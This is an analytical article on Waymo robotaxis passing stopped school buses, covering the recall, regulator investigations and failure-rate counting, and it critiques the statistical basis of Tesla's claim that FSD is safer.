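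The cars had detected the buses, since they were stopping for them. The fault began with a prediction of intent, but that prediction may not have been far wrong, because a bus driver at a stop does intend to move off eventually. Driving past was still wrong, because the law requires other drivers to wait regardless of what the bus driver intends. Waymo says its new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying put when a bus has its signals on. That change makes the cars follow the rule but doesn't necessarily improve their predictions.

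This is the clearest case here of a car breaking a rule because of a prediction of intent. It shows why a better reading of intent can't replace traffic rules, since a car should still wait even if it infers that the bus driver wants it to move. The recall report doesn't explain how Waymo trained the prediction software, so the case isn't evidence for or against imitation.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the fix sufficient and would not suspend service around schools, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

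### Violations after the fix

In one of the recorded violations, a Waymo drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The school district told Waymo in a letter of 20 November that five incidents had happened that month after software updates. The update took until 17 November to reach every car, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. But by late January the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesperson said the incidents had continued after the December recall.

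*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the cars had trouble recognising the signals on some buses, a perception problem separate from the fault in the recall. Waymo hasn't explained publicly what the data showed. If it used the data for training, it was teaching the software about a particular kind of signal instead of waiting for ordinary driving to supply enough examples.

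An incident on 12 January fits that explanation, but a person also made a mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a wide street in Austin. Because its software was uncertain, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and waited for an answer. The worker wrongly answered no, and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out.

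The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed that bus, and people were driving the other five. Four of those five passed while the Waymo was waiting. An imitation model trained on recordings from that street would have learned to pass the bus, much as Tesla's network would learn rolling stops. The NTSB is still investigating and has published only preliminary findings.

NHTSA opened another inquiry on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the recall fixed the problem, and it was still open in mid-November. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)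 reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. Its vehicles could still have committed violations in that time, since the first known incident in the recall report didn't lead to a citation.

NHTSA's finding proves that violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced them. For example, if Waymos passed 20 buses in the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the update, and 34 more in the next 34 school weeks, about 63% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly average fell from 2.5 to 1. NHTSA has not published the total, so the real change could be larger or smaller. A growing fleet would also encounter more buses each week.

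### Counting failures without counting encounters

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of encounters in which a failure could have happened. Most published figures about these cars give only the number of failures. The cameras on Austin's school buses, for example, photograph vehicles that fail to stop but don't count those that do.

The figures both sides have cited don't show whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses more or less often than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a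 year. He is confident that Waymo does better than people. But his figure for encounters is national, while the violations are from Austin, and there is no figure for how often human drivers met a stopped bus.

Suppose Waymo's cars met between 400 and 2,000 stopped buses a week in Austin. Over 20 school weeks that makes 8,000 to 40,000 encounters, with 24 violations. Suppose also that human drivers had 10,000 violations in 2 million to 20 million encounters. The table shows the share of encounters in which each passed the bus illegally:

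| | People had 2 million encounters | People had 20 million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo had 8,000 encounters | Waymo 0.30%, people 0.50% | Waymo 0.30%, people 0.05% |
| Waymo had 40,000 encounters | Waymo 0.06%, people 0.50% | Waymo 0.06%, people 0.05% |

Waymo's 24 violations and human drivers' 10,000 could mean that Waymo is about eight times better than people or six times worse, depending on how often each encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo could supply its own number, because its cars record what they encounter. The district would have to estimate the figure for human drivers, for instance by counting every car that reaches a stopped bus on a sample of routes.

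The evidence about animals has the same problem. We can't calculate a rate from two pets hit in San Francisco and an unknown number of clips in Utah, because nobody has published how often these cars encounter cats or deer.

### Tesla's school bus and its claim to be twice as safe

In June 2026, Elluswamy showed a passenger's video of a driverless Tesla taxi in Houston stopping for a school bus, waiting for the children to get out and then driving on. A month earlier, Reuters had reported, citing former employees, that FSD had recently still been failing to stop for school buses. That report is compatible with the video, which shows only one stop.

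The video is weak evidence that the car reads intent, because obeying the law requires it to recognise the bus's lights and stop arm, not predict what any child will do. Waymo's recalled cars also stopped at first, so it matters whether the bus had switched off its signals before the Tesla moved. Elluswamy mentioned only that the car waited for the children. Four former employees told Reuters that before public displays, Tesla's staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on specific hazards. If they did the same in Houston, the car's behaviour there may owe more to that preparation than to general fleet data.

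Elluswamy also claimed that driving with FSD is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. Tesla's executives had made larger claims before. In July 2025 its finance chief said FSD was 10 times safer than human drivers, and in November Musk presented a chart showing 85% fewer crashes, which would make it between six and seven times safer.

Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's methods, and 10 of them considered the result misleading marketing. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a federal figure for all crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters found that this mismatch alone made FSD look three times safer than it should have. Correcting it would reduce a claim of 10 times safer to about 3.3 times.

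Other choices also favoured Tesla. Its cars are about four years old on average and have newer safety features than the much older US fleet. Jacobs reports in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* that Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on within the five seconds before it, whereas the federal standard is 30 seconds. Tesla's count therefore leaves out a crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over from FSD.

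In June, Elluswamy compared FSD with manually driven Teslas, an improvement because it largely removes the difference in the cars' age. But drivers still choose when to use FSD, and Jacobs notes that they often switch it off in harder situations. Suppose people and FSD are equally safe, with one crash per million miles on easy roads and six on hard ones. FSD drives 50 million miles, all on easy roads, and has 50 crashes. People also drive 50 million miles, but 10 million of them are on hard roads, and they have 100 crashes. FSD would look twice as safe although it was no safer on either kind of road. To show how much of FSD's advantage is real, Tesla would have to publish crash rates for FSD and human drivers on the same kinds of road and in the same conditions.

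Reuters describes Waymo's methods as comparatively rigorous. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that Waymo's data show its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause serious-injury crashes, but that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both findings can be true because close calls injure nobody, which also makes a serious-injury rate a poor measure of how well a car anticipates people. It would leave out the school bus violations, which involved no collisions, and the Santa Monica crash, where the girl's injuries were minor.
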